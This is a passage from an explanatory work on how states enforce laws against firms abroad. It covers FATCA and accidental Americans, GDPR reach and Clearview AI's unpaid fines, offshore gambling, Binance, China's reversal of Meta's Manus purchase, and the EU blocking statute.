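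Naked Capitalism's *Evaluation of a new international policy instrument to curb offshore tax evasion* (2024) reports that more than 100 countries, including all the significant offshore centres, now collect and exchange such data. It describes large improvements in compliance, as people brought money home or declared the income from it, and tax authorities used the data in audits.

The United States has not joined the standard. According to Tax Justice Network's *Redistributive hypocrisy* (2017), it also did not automatically send back equivalent information under its FATCA agreements. A Brazilian hiding money from Brazil's tax authority now runs a risk by using a Swiss bank, but the standard does not oblige an American bank to report an account held by a Delaware company. The standard also gives other countries no equivalent of FATCA's 30 per cent tax to press the United States to join.

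Foreigners clearly have a reason to hide money in the United States, but the evidence that they have done so is limited, and nobody has a reliable figure for how much they have moved. Max Schaub and a co-author, whose work the Tax Justice Network article summarises, compared foreigners' deposits and other claims on banks in havens and elsewhere before and after 2010. On average, havens lost more investment when automatic exchange came in than they had in the 2008 financial crisis, while investment in other countries grew rapidly between 2010 and 2014. But the first exchanges under the Common Reporting Standard took place in 2017, so they cannot have caused the growth up to 2014, though some investors may have moved early. De Simone and Stomberg's later analyses, which they call exploratory, also point to foreigners using the United States as a tax haven.

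### Accidental Americans

FATCA burdens many people who have nothing to hide. A bank that earns little from its American customers may find it cheaper to turn them away, as Orval would if its Americans brought in only $0.2 million. Greenback, a tax firm for Americans abroad, reports in *FATCA in Europe* (2026) that some banks do refuse them because of the cost of compliance. The number of people giving up American citizenship rose from fewer than 1,000 in 2009 to more than 4,000 in 2015. Andrews reports that De Simone and Lester think FATCA was probably the main reason many of them did so, though nobody recorded their motives.

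"Accidental Americans" have the strongest complaint. They are citizens because they were born in the United States, but they have no other real tie to it. One of them, known in court papers as JC, lives in Belgium. In 2020, his bank there asked him to fill in an American tax form. He and an association of accidental Americans complained to the Belgian Data Protection Authority that sending his data to the IRS broke the GDPR.

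The authority agreed and banned the transfers in 2023, but a Brussels court annulled the ban because the authority had not explained it adequately. In April 2025 the authority ruled against the transfers again, this time giving the finance ministry a year to fix or stop them, as Freshfields' *Belgian DPA's new FATCA ruling adds pressure on EU-US data transfers* explains. The government appealed, and in November 2025 the court referred 13 questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

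JC's side has a serious argument that the reporting is disproportionate. Belgium reports American account holders even when there is no sign that they have evaded tax, and its agreement sets no limit on how long the IRS may keep the data. PPC Land's *CJEU takes on FATCA* (2026) cites a 2022 judgment in which the Court of Justice said tax authorities may not collect personal data in a "general and undifferentiated manner".

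Belgium's main defence is Article 96 of the GDPR, which preserves agreements that EU countries made before 24 May 2016 if those agreements complied with EU law at the time. Belgium signed its agreement in 2014. France's highest administrative court has rejected similar challenges, most recently in January 2024, and a Dutch court let transfers continue in July 2025. The Brussels court did not find the 2019 French ruling persuasive, because that ruling dealt with proportionality only briefly and came before the 2022 judgment.

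The Belgian court has also asked whether it matters that the United States does not guarantee to send equivalent data back (*Case C-804/25, Autorité de protection des données*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). If it does, America's absence from the Common Reporting Standard could weaken its claim to information from Europe.

EU governments seem to want the transfers to continue. The negotiating position they agreed in October 2026 on changes to EU digital law states that the GDPR allows repeated exchanges of tax data where an important public interest requires them. The text does not name FATCA, and the European Parliament has yet to adopt its own position. As of November 2026, the Court of Justice had set no date for a ruling, and European banks were still reporting their American customers. A ruling against Belgium could force it to renegotiate its agreement or stop the transfers.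 If it stopped them, Belgian banks would probably face the 30 per cent tax again.

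## How far does the GDPR bind companies with no presence in Europe?

The GDPR, the privacy law that JC invoked to keep his bank data from the IRS, also applies to many companies that have no office, staff or servers in Europe. It has applied since May 2018 and governs the "processing" of personal data, which covers almost anything an organisation does with information about identifiable people. Article 3 determines which foreign companies must obey, though whether they do depends largely on what they stand to lose in Europe.

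Under Article 3 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), a company can come under the law in three ways:

- It has an establishment in the EU, such as a branch or subsidiary, and processes data in the context of that establishment's activities.
- It offers goods or services to people in the EU, even free ones.
- It monitors the behaviour of people in the EU, as far as that behaviour takes place there.

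If a company has an establishment in the EU, the location of its computers doesn't affect whether the GDPR applies. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, gives the example of a drug company in Stockholm that handles all its clinical trial data in Singapore. The GDPR applies to the work in Singapore, even if none of the patients has ever been to Europe.

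The GDPR applies to companies with no base in the EU if they offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour there. What matters is where those people are, not their nationality. An American start-up is covered if its app guides tourists around Paris and Rome, wherever the tourists come from. A bank in Taiwan is not covered merely because some of its local customers are German citizens.

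The GDPR can also bind a foreign company's suppliers. If an American health app has users in Europe, the American cloud provider that stores their data must also comply. But a Mexican shop with only Mexican customers does not come under the GDPR by hiring a Spanish firm to handle its data, although the Spanish firm must follow the rules. The EU therefore does not use its data firms to regulate their foreign clients the way the United States uses its banks.

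### Three websites

Under the GDPR, a company counts as offering goods or services to people in the EU only if it intends to serve them. The European Data Protection Board lists nine signs of that intention, which regulators weigh together. The signs include naming an EU country in an offer, advertising there, using a web address that ends in ".de", quoting European customers, delivering to Europe, and using a language or currency other than the company's own.

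The first is a recipe blog, written in English by a retired cook in Halifax. People in Ireland can read it and a few of them email her, but neither fact brings her under the GDPR.

The second is the online shop of a furniture maker in Toronto, which starts to show prices in euros. This is a sign of targeting, because Canadians don't pay in euros, but it may not be enough by itself. If the shop also delivers to Germany, the GDPR fairly clearly applies. The EDPB reaches the same conclusion about a Turkish website that sells photo albums, takes euros and posts its albums to France, Germany and the Benelux countries. Euro prices would be much weaker evidence of targeting on a site in Montenegro, where the euro is the everyday currency.

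The third is a free weather site in Vancouver that has never sought European readers. It recognises each visitor's device, records what that person reads and builds a profile for advertisers. If it profiles a reader in Lyon, the GDPR applies to that profiling. In monitoring cases, the EDPB does not require an intention to target Europeans, but it does consider the company's purpose. It does not treat all online data collection as monitoring, though analysing people's habits or predicting their preferences usually counts. The cook in Halifax might come under the law after all if she installed an advertising tool that tracked her Irish readers in this way.

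### A representative who does not pay

Article 27 requires companies that are covered because they offer goods or services to people in the EU, or monitor their behavior there, to appoint a representative in an EU country where some of those people are. The law exempts public authorities, as well as companies that process data only occasionally, don't handle sensitive data on a large scale, and are unlikely to put anyone at risk. A law firm or consultancy can represent many foreign companies at once under ordinary service contracts. The representative passes on messages from regulators and the public, keeps a record of what the company does with data, and must give regulators information on request.

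A regulator can send the representative a fine meant for the foreign company, but cannot make the representative pay it. According to the EDPB, representatives are directly liable only for their own duties to keep the record and supply information. So, unlike the representative that the product liability directive requires, a GDPR representative adds almost nothing to A, the assets the state can seize in the earlier model.

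Appointing a representative does not give a company an establishment in the EU, which would let it deal mainly with one lead regulator, in the country of its main establishment. Without an establishment, the company has to deal with the regulator of every EU country separately, and several can fine it for the same conduct.

Lawmakers have extended this kind of legal reach well beyond privacy. Schrepel reviewed 34 EU digital laws, 20 of which reach firms with no establishment in the EU, and found 273 rules that define their scope. Establishment is still the most common trigger, in 52 of the rules, but he found seven others, including selling a product in the EU and having users there. Some triggers are easily met. A foreign cryptocurrency platform can serve Europeans without authorisation as long as they approach it first, but it loses that exemption if it sends them a single marketing email.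 The largest group of rules, 72, exempts areas such as national security and research, as well as very small firms. Schrepel's count covers only the wording of the laws, and a firm abroad may still ignore them.

### Clearview AI and its fines

Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, has done that. The Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025) describes how the company's software searches the public internet for pictures of faces, turns each face into a set of numbers and stores the result in a database. A client, usually a police force or security agency, uploads a photo of someone, and the system returns the closest matches from the database, along with related information that can help identify the person.

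Clearview AI operated largely unnoticed until the New York Times wrote about it in 2020. According to noyb, an Austrian privacy group led by the lawyer Max Schrems, Clearview says it has collected more than 60 billion photos. In 2021 noyb and the British charity Privacy International complained to regulators in five countries. IAPP's *EU advocacy groups file claims against Clearview AI* reports that Clearview answered that it had never had a contract with a customer in the EU.

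That was no defence to a charge of monitoring people in Europe, and five regulators fined the company:

| Country | Decision | Fine | Further penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million | – |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million | – |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million | – |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million | €5.2 million |
| Netherlands | May 2024 | €30.5 million | Up to €5.1 million |

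The four EU fines come to €90.5 million, or about €101 million with the further penalties. The regulators seem to have collected none of it. By October 2025 Clearview had neither paid the EU fines nor stopped processing Europeans' data, according to CyberInsider. According to the EDPB's *Facial recognition*, the French regulator gave Clearview two months to show that it was obeying an order to delete data on people in France, and added a penalty of €5.2 million when Clearview sent nothing.

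The Dutch regulator found several breaches, including Clearview's lack of an Article 27 representative (EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview* lists the others). Clearview called the decision "unenforceable" in a press statement quoted by Tech Monitor. But it did not file an objection with the regulator, and so lost the right to appeal, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands' DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*. Clearview probably let the deadline pass because it did not expect to have to pay the €30.5 million.

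### Is a stored photograph "monitoring"?

Clearview went to court only in Britain. British law contains its own copy of the GDPR, with the same Article 3. In 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), ruled that the ICO had no power to fine Clearview, because the company served only foreign law enforcement and security agencies. The ICO appealed, and on 6 October 2025 the Upper Tribunal decided that the ICO did have the power.

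The Upper Tribunal held that automatically collecting, sorting and storing data can be monitoring, even with no human involved, if somebody might later use the data to profile people. Clearview had argued that monitoring requires "watchfulness". On that view, the company only gathers and stores pictures, and the police do any watching. Slaughter and May's *London calling* recounts the ICO barrister's argument that a video camera in a hotel lobby monitors the guests even if nobody is looking at the screen, because the recording is there for anyone who needs it.

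The comparison fits Clearview's purpose, since the company built its database so that clients could look people up, but it fits the data less well. A camera records what guests do, whereas one portrait from a company website reveals little about a person's behaviour. Clearview's case weakens as the photos accumulate, because a dozen photos of the same woman, with links to the pages where they appeared, may show where she goes and whom she meets.

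The tribunal had a second reason, which seems safer because it does not treat storage as monitoring. Article 3 covers processing "related to" monitoring, and the tribunal held that another party may do the monitoring. So even if only the police monitor people, Clearview's processing is related to that monitoring because it supplies what they need to do it.

Clearview also argued that the GDPR did not cover it because its clients were governments. The GDPR does not apply to activities that EU countries have kept under their own control, such as national security. The tribunal held that this exclusion does not protect a private company merely because it sells to foreign states.

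The law firm Slaughter and May warns that foreign AI developers who scrape data about people in Britain or the EU may also be monitoring them. The ruling makes this easier to argue. But the judges gave weight to purpose, and a developer who collects web pages to train a chatbot is not usually trying to find out what particular people do.

The Upper Tribunal sent the question of whether Clearview had broken the law back to the First-tier Tribunal, which must now assume that the ICO had jurisdiction. But Clearview got permission to appeal in December 2025, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out the three issues: whether Clearview itself monitors people, whether its work is related to its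 clients' monitoring, and whether serving foreign states exempts it. Privacy International, which is supporting the ICO, says Clearview loses the whole appeal if it loses on the first issue. No judgment had appeared by early December 2026.

### Little to lose

Clearview has no known offices or customers in the EU, so A, the assets regulators can reach, and V, the future profit from the market, are both close to zero. Defying the regulators therefore costs Clearview almost nothing, even if they are certain to find the breach and however large the fine. Regulators could ask for help abroad, but American courts do not generally enforce other countries' fines.

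Threatening to cut off market access does not work here either. The Dutch regulator has declared that any Dutch organisation that uses Clearview breaks the law, but Clearview says it has no business in the Netherlands. The company loses something if it ever hoped to sell to European police forces, and CPO Magazine reasonably points out that the growing fines are a barrier to entering the European market, but it would still lose much more by complying.

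Clearview argued in its British appeal that an order to delete data could end its business, according to Burt (2026), *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. That may be a lawyer's exaggeration, but there is a plausible reason for it: a photo of a face does not usually reveal where the person lives. If Clearview cannot pick out the British or French faces, it can obey a national order only by deleting far more data than the order covers. In Bradford's theory, this kind of non-divisibility is a reason for firms to follow European rules everywhere, but it gives a firm that earns nothing in Europe a reason not to follow them at all.

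In August 2024, eight days before it announced the Clearview fine, the Dutch regulator fined Uber, another American company, under the same law. The fine was €290 million, more than nine times Clearview's, for sending European drivers' data to the United States without proper safeguards. Unlike Clearview, Uber has a European headquarters in Amsterdam, where the regulator can inspect it and the state can seize its property, and it earns money from passengers across the EU. Uber had already stopped the breach, and although it called the fine unjustified, it challenged it through the legal system instead of ignoring it.

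Regulators and campaigners have therefore turned to Clearview's managers, who may be easier to reach than its money. The Dutch regulator said in 2024 that it would investigate whether it could fine them personally. Computable's *AP toont tanden in acties tegen Uber en Clearview* (2024) describes this as a step in case the fines could not be collected, as had happened with the French and Greek ones. On 28 October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint with Austrian prosecutors against the company and its managers, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). The GDPR lets EU countries add their own criminal penalties, and Austria has done so for some breaches.

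noyb says the managers could face prison if the complaint leads to a conviction, particularly if they travel to Europe. The same pressure worked on Zarrab and Atilla in the Halkbank case. But noyb's complaint only asks prosecutors to act, and an American executive can avoid most of the risk by staying out of Europe.

### Companies that had something to lose

Unlike Clearview, most foreign firms subject to the GDPR have at least some European customers, so in 2018 they had to decide whether those customers were worth the cost of complying.

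Some American newspapers blocked European readers rather than comply with the GDPR. Jeff South reported for Nieman Lab in August 2018 that more than 1,000 American news sites were still blocking visitors from Europe two months after the law took effect, including about a third of the 100 largest newspapers. A regional paper earns very little from a reader in Portugal, so this is what the model predicts when C, the cost of complying, is larger than V. Blocking also works legally, because the site then neither serves nor tracks Europeans. Clearview can't do the same, because the people it monitors are not its visitors.

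The reaction was larger among mobile apps. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They attribute the disappearance of about a third of the available apps to the GDPR, and find that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. The timing fits, but the law affected the whole store at once, so it is hard to rule out other changes that Google made around then. The figures also include European developers, who could not avoid the GDPR by giving up European users. The figures are better evidence that the law was expensive for small developers than that foreign developers left the European market.

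Many firms that stayed changed how they treated Europeans, and some changed how they treated everyone. Peukert, Bechtold, Batikas and Kretschmer (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, recorded the connections that more than 110,000 websites made to outside technology companies, from a year before the GDPR took effect to six months after. The sites cut these connections substantially, including sites that the GDPR did not legally bind.

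This looks like a stronger Brussels effect than the moderate one that Yu, Yin and Zimmeck found in 2026. Both studies may be right. In the earlier one, the changes were greatest among less popular sites, which probably have less money to run separate versions for Europe and the rest of the world. Yu and colleagues looked only at popular sites. Six months is also a short time, and sites that cut back in a hurry in 2018 could have restored their trackers later.

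*Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) gives the best estimate of the GDPR's cost to companies. It compares firms with more and less exposure to the EU market, before and after 2018, in 61 countries and 34 industries. The more exposed firms' profits fell by 8 per cent and their sales by 2 per cent relative to the others. Because profits fell much more than sales, most of the damage probably came from higher costs rather than lost customers.

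As a rough guide, a firm that would lose 8 per cent of its total profit by complying does better to leave Europe only if it earns less than 8 per cent of its profit there. Small technology companies lost almost twice as much profit as the average exposed firm, while large ones were relatively unaffected. The firms with the most reason to leave were therefore often small, and the large companies that European regulators most wanted to control could easily afford to stay.

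## What happened to companies that moved abroad to escape a regulator?

Most companies that move abroad still need something the old country controls. Offshore gambling sites and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, for example, needed American customers. The facial recognition company Clearview could ignore European regulators because it earned nothing in Europe. The AI company Manus had given up its Chinese customers, yet China still undid its sale to Meta.

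### Offshore gambling

Gary Kaplan took bets in New York until his arrest in 1993. He then moved his business to Florida, the Caribbean and finally Costa Rica, where it became BetonSports. Other sites operated offshore from the start, often from places that licensed online gambling. PartyGaming was based in Gibraltar and PokerStars on the Isle of Man. Offshore sites avoided American licences and taxes, but they still needed American players and a way to move those players' money. PartyGaming earned about three-quarters of its revenue in the United States.

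Congress targeted the payments with the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of October 2006, which made it a crime for a gambling business to accept payment for bets that federal or state law already prohibited. The Act also required regulators to make banks and card companies block these payments. Like FATCA, it made intermediaries do much of the enforcement, though banks did not have to comply fully until June 2010.

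The online gambling companies listed on the London Stock Exchange quickly left the American market after Congress passed the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act in 2006. PartyGaming's shares lost more than half their value in a day, and the company stopped taking American players' money as soon as President Bush signed the act. PokerStars, Full Tilt Poker and Absolute Poker, which were privately owned, stayed and picked up many of the players the listed companies had given up.

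In January 2007, American agents arrested the two founders of Neteller, an Isle of Man company that carried much of the money between players and gambling sites. Neteller left the American market and later forfeited $136 million. According to prosecutors, the remaining poker sites then disguised payments as purchases of goods such as golf balls and jewellery from fake online shops. They also allegedly put $10 million into a small Utah bank in return for its help with payments. In April 2011, prosecutors charged the founders of all three sites with crimes including bank fraud and seized the sites' web addresses.

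PokerStars stopped serving Americans. In 2012, without admitting wrongdoing, it agreed to pay $731 million, including $184 million to repay Full Tilt's foreign customers.

Even so, staying in the American market may have been more profitable. PartyGaming gave up most of its revenue by leaving and still paid $105 million in 2009 over its earlier American business. PokerStars kept its American players for another four and a half years and became the largest poker site in the world. Its owners sold it for $4.9 billion in 2014. In terms of the earlier model, the chance of punishment, q, turned out to be high, but the punishment came late and cost less than the business was worth.

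Returning to the United States was also slow and expensive. New Jersey suspended PokerStars' licence application in 2013, largely because its founder was still under indictment, and licensed the site only after the company was sold. In 2021 a later owner, Flutter, paid Kentucky $300 million over bets placed before 2011. By then Flutter also owned the American betting company FanDuel, so it had plenty of property that an American court could seize.

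The managers risked prison. American agents arrested David Carruthers, the chief executive of BetonSports, in July 2006 while he was changing planes in Texas on his way from Britain to Costa Rica. He was later sentenced to 33 months. Police in the Dominican Republic caught Gary Kaplan, the company's founder, who got 51 months. Isai Scheinberg, the founder of PokerStars, surrendered in January 2020, almost nine years after his indictment, and was sentenced to time served and a $30,000 fine.

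### Binance

Changpeng Zhao founded Binance in Shanghai in 2017 and moved it out of China within months, when the government shut down the country's cryptocurrency exchanges. It went to Japan, where the regulator warned it in March 2018 for operating without registration. It then announced a move to Malta, but Malta's regulator said in February 2020 that it had never authorised the company. By then, Zhao was claiming that Binance had no headquarters.

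Having no headquarters makes it harder for any state to claim jurisdiction over a company as the place where it is run, but the United States had jurisdiction over Binance because it had American customers. An exchange needs plenty of buyers and sellers to be attractive, and large American trading firms did a lot of the trading on Binance. In 2019 Binance opened a separate American exchange and said it would block Americans from the main one. According to the Justice Department, Binance staff then helped the most valuable American customers hide where they were.

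Because Binance served Americans, it had to register with the Treasury and check its customers for money laundering, and it could face sanctions charges. Its software matched buyers and sellers automatically, and from 2018 to 2022 it matched Americans with people in Iran in trades worth at least $898 million. Binance had therefore caused its American customers to break US sanctions, much as BNP Paribas had caused American banks to do so. This basis for liability does not depend on dollar clearing, so it would apply even if every trade were in cryptocurrency.

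In November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. It also made partly overlapping settlements with other agencies, including one with OFAC for $969 million.

Zhao lived in the United Arab Emirates, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, but he flew to Seattle and pleaded guilty to failing to maintain proper controls against money laundering. He paid a $50 million fine, resigned as chief executive and served four months in prison, although prosecutors had asked for three years. His fortune was mostly his stake in Binance, which may explain why he settled along with the company. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025.

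The pardon did not cancel the company's own obligations. Binance had promised to leave the American market completely and accept two independent monitors, one for three years on behalf of the Justice Department and one for five on behalf of the Treasury. As with BNP, the monitors let the American authorities see what the company's offices abroad were doing. By September 2025 Binance was reportedly negotiating an early end to the Justice Department's monitoring. In December 2025 it obtained licences from Abu Dhabi's financial regulator to run its global exchange from there, so its main business finally had a regulator.

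### Manus leaves Beijing

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as analysing shares without step-by-step instructions. Engineers at a Beijing company developed the early version and released it in March 2025. The company's first serious trouble was with the United States. That spring it raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark, a Silicon Valley investor, and the US Treasury began investigating whether the investment broke American limits on funding Chinese AI. According to the Miami Herald's *China's Meta backlash renders Manus Model 'officially dead'*, American officials asked whether Communist Party officials had visited the company's offices and whether the company used Chinese AI models.

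In mid-2025 Manus moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* (Gordon, 2026) suggests that the move may have been a response to American scrutiny and could also have helped the company get advanced American chips. Chinese officials reportedly accepted the move on condition that Manus keep close ties to China's technology industry.

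Meta bought Manus in December 2025 for an undisclosed price, which press estimates put at $2 billion to $2.5 billion. By then Manus had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco. Meta said that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would end its operations in China, according to the Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). Manus seemed to need nothing more from China, but its founders still had ties there. One of them, Xiao Hong, had owned 28 per cent of the Beijing company in early 2025.

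On 8 January 2026 China's commerce ministry announced that it would assess whether the sale complied with Chinese law. In March, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, summoned Xiao and his co-founder Ji Yichao from Singapore to Beijing. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that officials questioned them and told them they could not leave China. The Wall Street Journal described the restriction as guidance rather than a formal ban, and the commerce ministry said it knew nothing about the matter. On 27 April an office within the NDRC prohibited the acquisition in a single sentence and ordered the parties to undo it.

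### Did China have jurisdiction?

The office acted under China's Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment, which took effect in 2021. These let officials block a foreign investor from gaining control of important information technology or other key technologies if the deal affects national security. If the deal has already gone through, they can order the buyer to dispose of the shares or assets and restore the situation before the deal.

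Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) gives two reasons for using these rules instead of export controls. China's list of controlled technologies did not specifically cover AI agents or large language models, and the export rules gave officials no power to undo a completed sale.

China blocked Meta's acquisition of Manus under its foreign investment security review rules, which apply to investment in China. Trivium China's *China blocks Meta's Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* points out that Meta had bought a company in Singapore, so it was not clear that the rules covered the deal. The order included no reasons, and lawyers have had to work out the legal argument themselves.

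Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots* offers the best reconstruction of the officials' reasoning, based on two pieces of wording. China's Foreign Investment Law covers investment made "directly or indirectly", and the order prohibited the acquisition of "the Manus project" rather than of any particular company. On this reading, officials treated the development in Beijing, the move to Singapore and the sale to Meta as one continuous transfer of a Chinese project to a foreign buyer. The development and much of the move took place on Chinese territory, and the sale merely prompted officials to act.

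*The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion, that Chinese regulators generally look more at where a company's technology, staff and data come from than at where it has its registered office. American officials reason similarly. In 2020 they ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business, almost three years after the purchase that had created it. They had a stronger connection to the company, though, because it had bought an American company and still had American users.

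China's case is weakest in claiming that the move and the sale were one transaction. The Singapore company dates from about 2023, before Manus existed as a product, and if officials did agree to the move in 2025, it is hard to describe the move later as evasion. The argument also has no obvious limit, because if early development in Beijing is enough, China could claim a say in the sale of any company that started there, however long ago it left.

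China has some support in international law, because national security is a flexible basis for jurisdiction. It is harder to say whether China's own rules covered the sale, and a court is unlikely to decide that, because Chinese law makes security review decisions final.

### Why did Meta give up Manus?

Meta said in April that its purchase of Manus "complied fully with applicable law". Yet it did not contest the order, according to *'Independent company': Manus leaves Meta after China block* (Stanciuc, 2026). From the start of June, it barred Manus staff from its internal data systems and told its own employees to move their projects off Manus (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*).

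Meta has not explained its decision publicly. Morgan Lewis lists several ways in which China can put pressure on parties abroad, including through the buyer's business in China and the founders' family ties there. Facebook is blocked in China, but Chinese companies pay Meta to advertise to customers elsewhere. Meta's annual report for 2024 puts revenue from China at about $18 billion, which is 11 per cent of the total and about nine times what Manus cost. Meta had a lot to lose if China cut off this advertising, although doing so would have hurt China's own exporters and there is no public evidence that China threatened it.

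The founders' inability to leave China also made Manus less valuable to Meta. Meta wanted the team as well as the software, and the founders could contribute little to a research group in California while confined to China.

Complying also cost Meta little. In August a group of Manus's former investors, including the Chinese technology company Tencent, bought the company back for $2 billion, according to Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026). If press estimates of the original price are right, Meta recovered most or all of its money. The investors also had reason to cooperate with Beijing, since Tencent's main business is in China.

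TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reports that Manus deleted some users' data from the period after the sale and was operating independently under its original founders by early September. Benchmark, the largest shareholder before the sale, did not join the buyback, and Tencent became the leading backer. The order therefore probably left Manus with more Chinese ownership than it had before Meta bought it. The order also could not undo what Meta's engineers had learned from working with the Manus team for five months.

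### Customers, payments, people and buyers

The three cases involved four levers, and each has a different weakness:

| Lever | Main targets | How a company can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Binance, PokerStars | Give up the market |
| Payments | Neteller, the poker sites | Disguise payments or use other channels |
| People | Carruthers, Zhao, the Manus founders | Keep founders and managers away from the state and its allies |
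| The buyer's interests | Meta | Stay independent, or sell to a buyer with little business in the state |

Payment controls removed the companies that cared most about staying respectable, but removing the rest took prosecutions. More than four years passed between the gambling act and the charges against the poker sites. Binance served Americans for about six years before it pleaded guilty. China took only four months to order Meta's purchase reversed, partly because it did not have to prove anything in court.

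Pressure on people can be quick because a state only needs the right person in its territory. It is also the lever most open to abuse. American prosecutors had to publish charges against Carruthers and Zhao and persuade a judge, or obtain a guilty plea. The Manus founders reportedly lost their freedom to travel without any public charge or ruling. Other founders can protect themselves by staying away, though that can mean not seeing their families.

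A regulator can use a buyer's business interests as leverage only when a company's owners want to sell. China left Manus alone in Singapore for about half a year and intervened only after the Meta deal. But many start-ups hope to sell to a large company eventually, and most large technology companies have suppliers or customers in China. The possibility of intervention could therefore make a start-up less valuable long before China acts.

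### The companies that got away

These cases are well known because governments pursued the companies, so they may make pursuit look more successful than it is. Suppose 100 companies moved abroad to escape a regulator, and the government pursued 20 of them and won against 15. Anyone who studied only those 20 cases would conclude that the government succeeded 75 per cent of the time, although it won against only 15 per cent of the companies that left.

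Nobody has the figures to do this calculation properly. Tech Brew's *No exit from Beijing* notes that the number of Chinese-founded companies that have moved to Singapore is unknown. The known cases also leave out companies that stayed at home because they expected the regulator to follow them, so they undercount the state's successes.

Some gambling companies stayed out of American prosecutors' reach for a long time. Jay Cohen and Steve Schillinger left jobs as traders in San Francisco to open World Sports Exchange in Antigua in 1996. American prosecutors charged them two years later. Cohen returned to the United States to fight the case and received a 21-month prison sentence, while Schillinger stayed in Antigua. Their site kept taking bets until 2013, about fifteen years after the charges.

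Bovada took over the American customers of Bodog, an offshore betting brand, in December 2011 and used a Latvian web address. Two months later American prosecutors seized bodog.com, which they could do because a Virginia company runs the .com register, but the players had already moved to the new site. Bodog's founder, Calvin Ayre, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour in 2017 and paid a $500,000 fine. Bovada kept operating and accepted cryptocurrency among other forms of payment. After Michigan's gambling regulator ordered it to leave the state in 2024, it blocked players there and then in several other states, but it still took bets from much of the country.

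Both sites' managers were willing to stay away from the United States, and neither site needed an American licence or a buyer with American business. PokerStars' owners wanted a legal American market and a multibillion-dollar sale, so they had to settle with the American authorities. A company can probably hold out longest if it is content to remain privately owned and disreputable, but that is hard for a company that needs billions of dollars from investors to accept.

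After China's order in the Manus case, some founders considered starting their companies in Singapore or Silicon Valley and hiring engineers in China only as inexpensive support staff, according to the Miami Herald. Such a company would never have had a Chinese headquarters or parent. China could still put pressure on the engineers, but it would have a much weaker argument that the company was ever Chinese.

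## How do other governments resist, and what happens to firms caught between two laws?

A government that objects to another state's laws can pass a blocking statute, which forbids companies on its territory to obey those laws or denies the laws effect there. A company subject to both laws must break one of them, and its choice depends largely on which government can hurt it more. The EU has had a blocking statute since 1996, but it did little to keep European companies in Iran when American sanctions returned in 2018. China first used its own blocking rules in May 2026.

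### How the EU's statute works

The EU adopted its statute after the United States threatened to punish foreign companies over business with Cuba, Iran and Libya. An annex lists the American measures it covers, which now concern only Cuba and Iran. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2271/96* (1996) sets four main rules:

- European courts and authorities may not recognise or enforce foreign judgments based on the listed laws.
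- Companies incorporated in the EU, and most people living there, may not comply with those laws, even through a subsidiary.
- Anyone who suffers a loss because of the laws may recover it from whoever caused it, if necessary through the seizure and sale of that person's property in the EU.
- A company whose interests the laws affect must tell the European Commission within 30 days.

Suppose an American family wins a Helms-Burton case in Florida against a Spanish hotel group whose Cuban resort stands on land confiscated from the family. Spanish courts would refuse to enforce the judgment. If the group had to pay out of its property in Florida, it could sue in Spain to recover the money, but it could collect only from the family's assets in Europe. This right to recover losses is less useful against sanctions, because the American government causes the loss and is generally immune from such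 suits.

A company can ask the European Commission for permission to comply with the foreign law if refusing would "seriously damage" its own interests or the EU's. The Commission considers, among other things, whether the company might go bankrupt or lose supplies it could not replace. The Commission's *What is the blocking statute?* describes these permissions as exceptions for specific circumstances. Each EU country sets its own penalties for breaking the statute, and in Germany the maximum fine is €500,000.

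### Iran after 2018

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. The EU, which wanted to keep the deal alive, added the returning American sanctions to the annex of its blocking statute, effective 7 August. Many large European companies left Iran anyway, including the carmaker Peugeot and the shipping company Maersk. Trade in goods between the EU and Iran fell from about €21 billion in 2017 to about €5 billion in 2019.

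The French oil company Total was unusually open about why it left Iran. It had signed a contract in 2017 to develop part of a huge Iranian gas field and had spent less than €40 million on it. Total said that American banks took part in more than 90 per cent of its financing and that it had over $10 billion invested in the United States. Any fine that a European government was likely to impose would have been smaller than what Total stood to lose in the United States.

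France, Germany and Britain also tried to give companies a way to trade without American banks by setting up INSTEX, a payment channel based in Paris, in January 2019. It was designed so that no money would cross Iran's border. For example, a German company selling medicine to Iran would be paid by a European company buying Iranian pistachios, while the Iranian buyer of the medicine would pay the pistachio grower.

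INSTEX completed its first transaction in March 2020 and never completed another. Its owners closed it in 2023 and blamed Iran for obstructing it. But the design also had a basic flaw. INSTEX needed imports from Iran to balance European exports, and Iran sold Europe little apart from oil, which INSTEX did not handle. It also could not protect its users, because the United States could still punish a company for the sale itself, however the buyer paid.

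### Bank Melli sues its phone company

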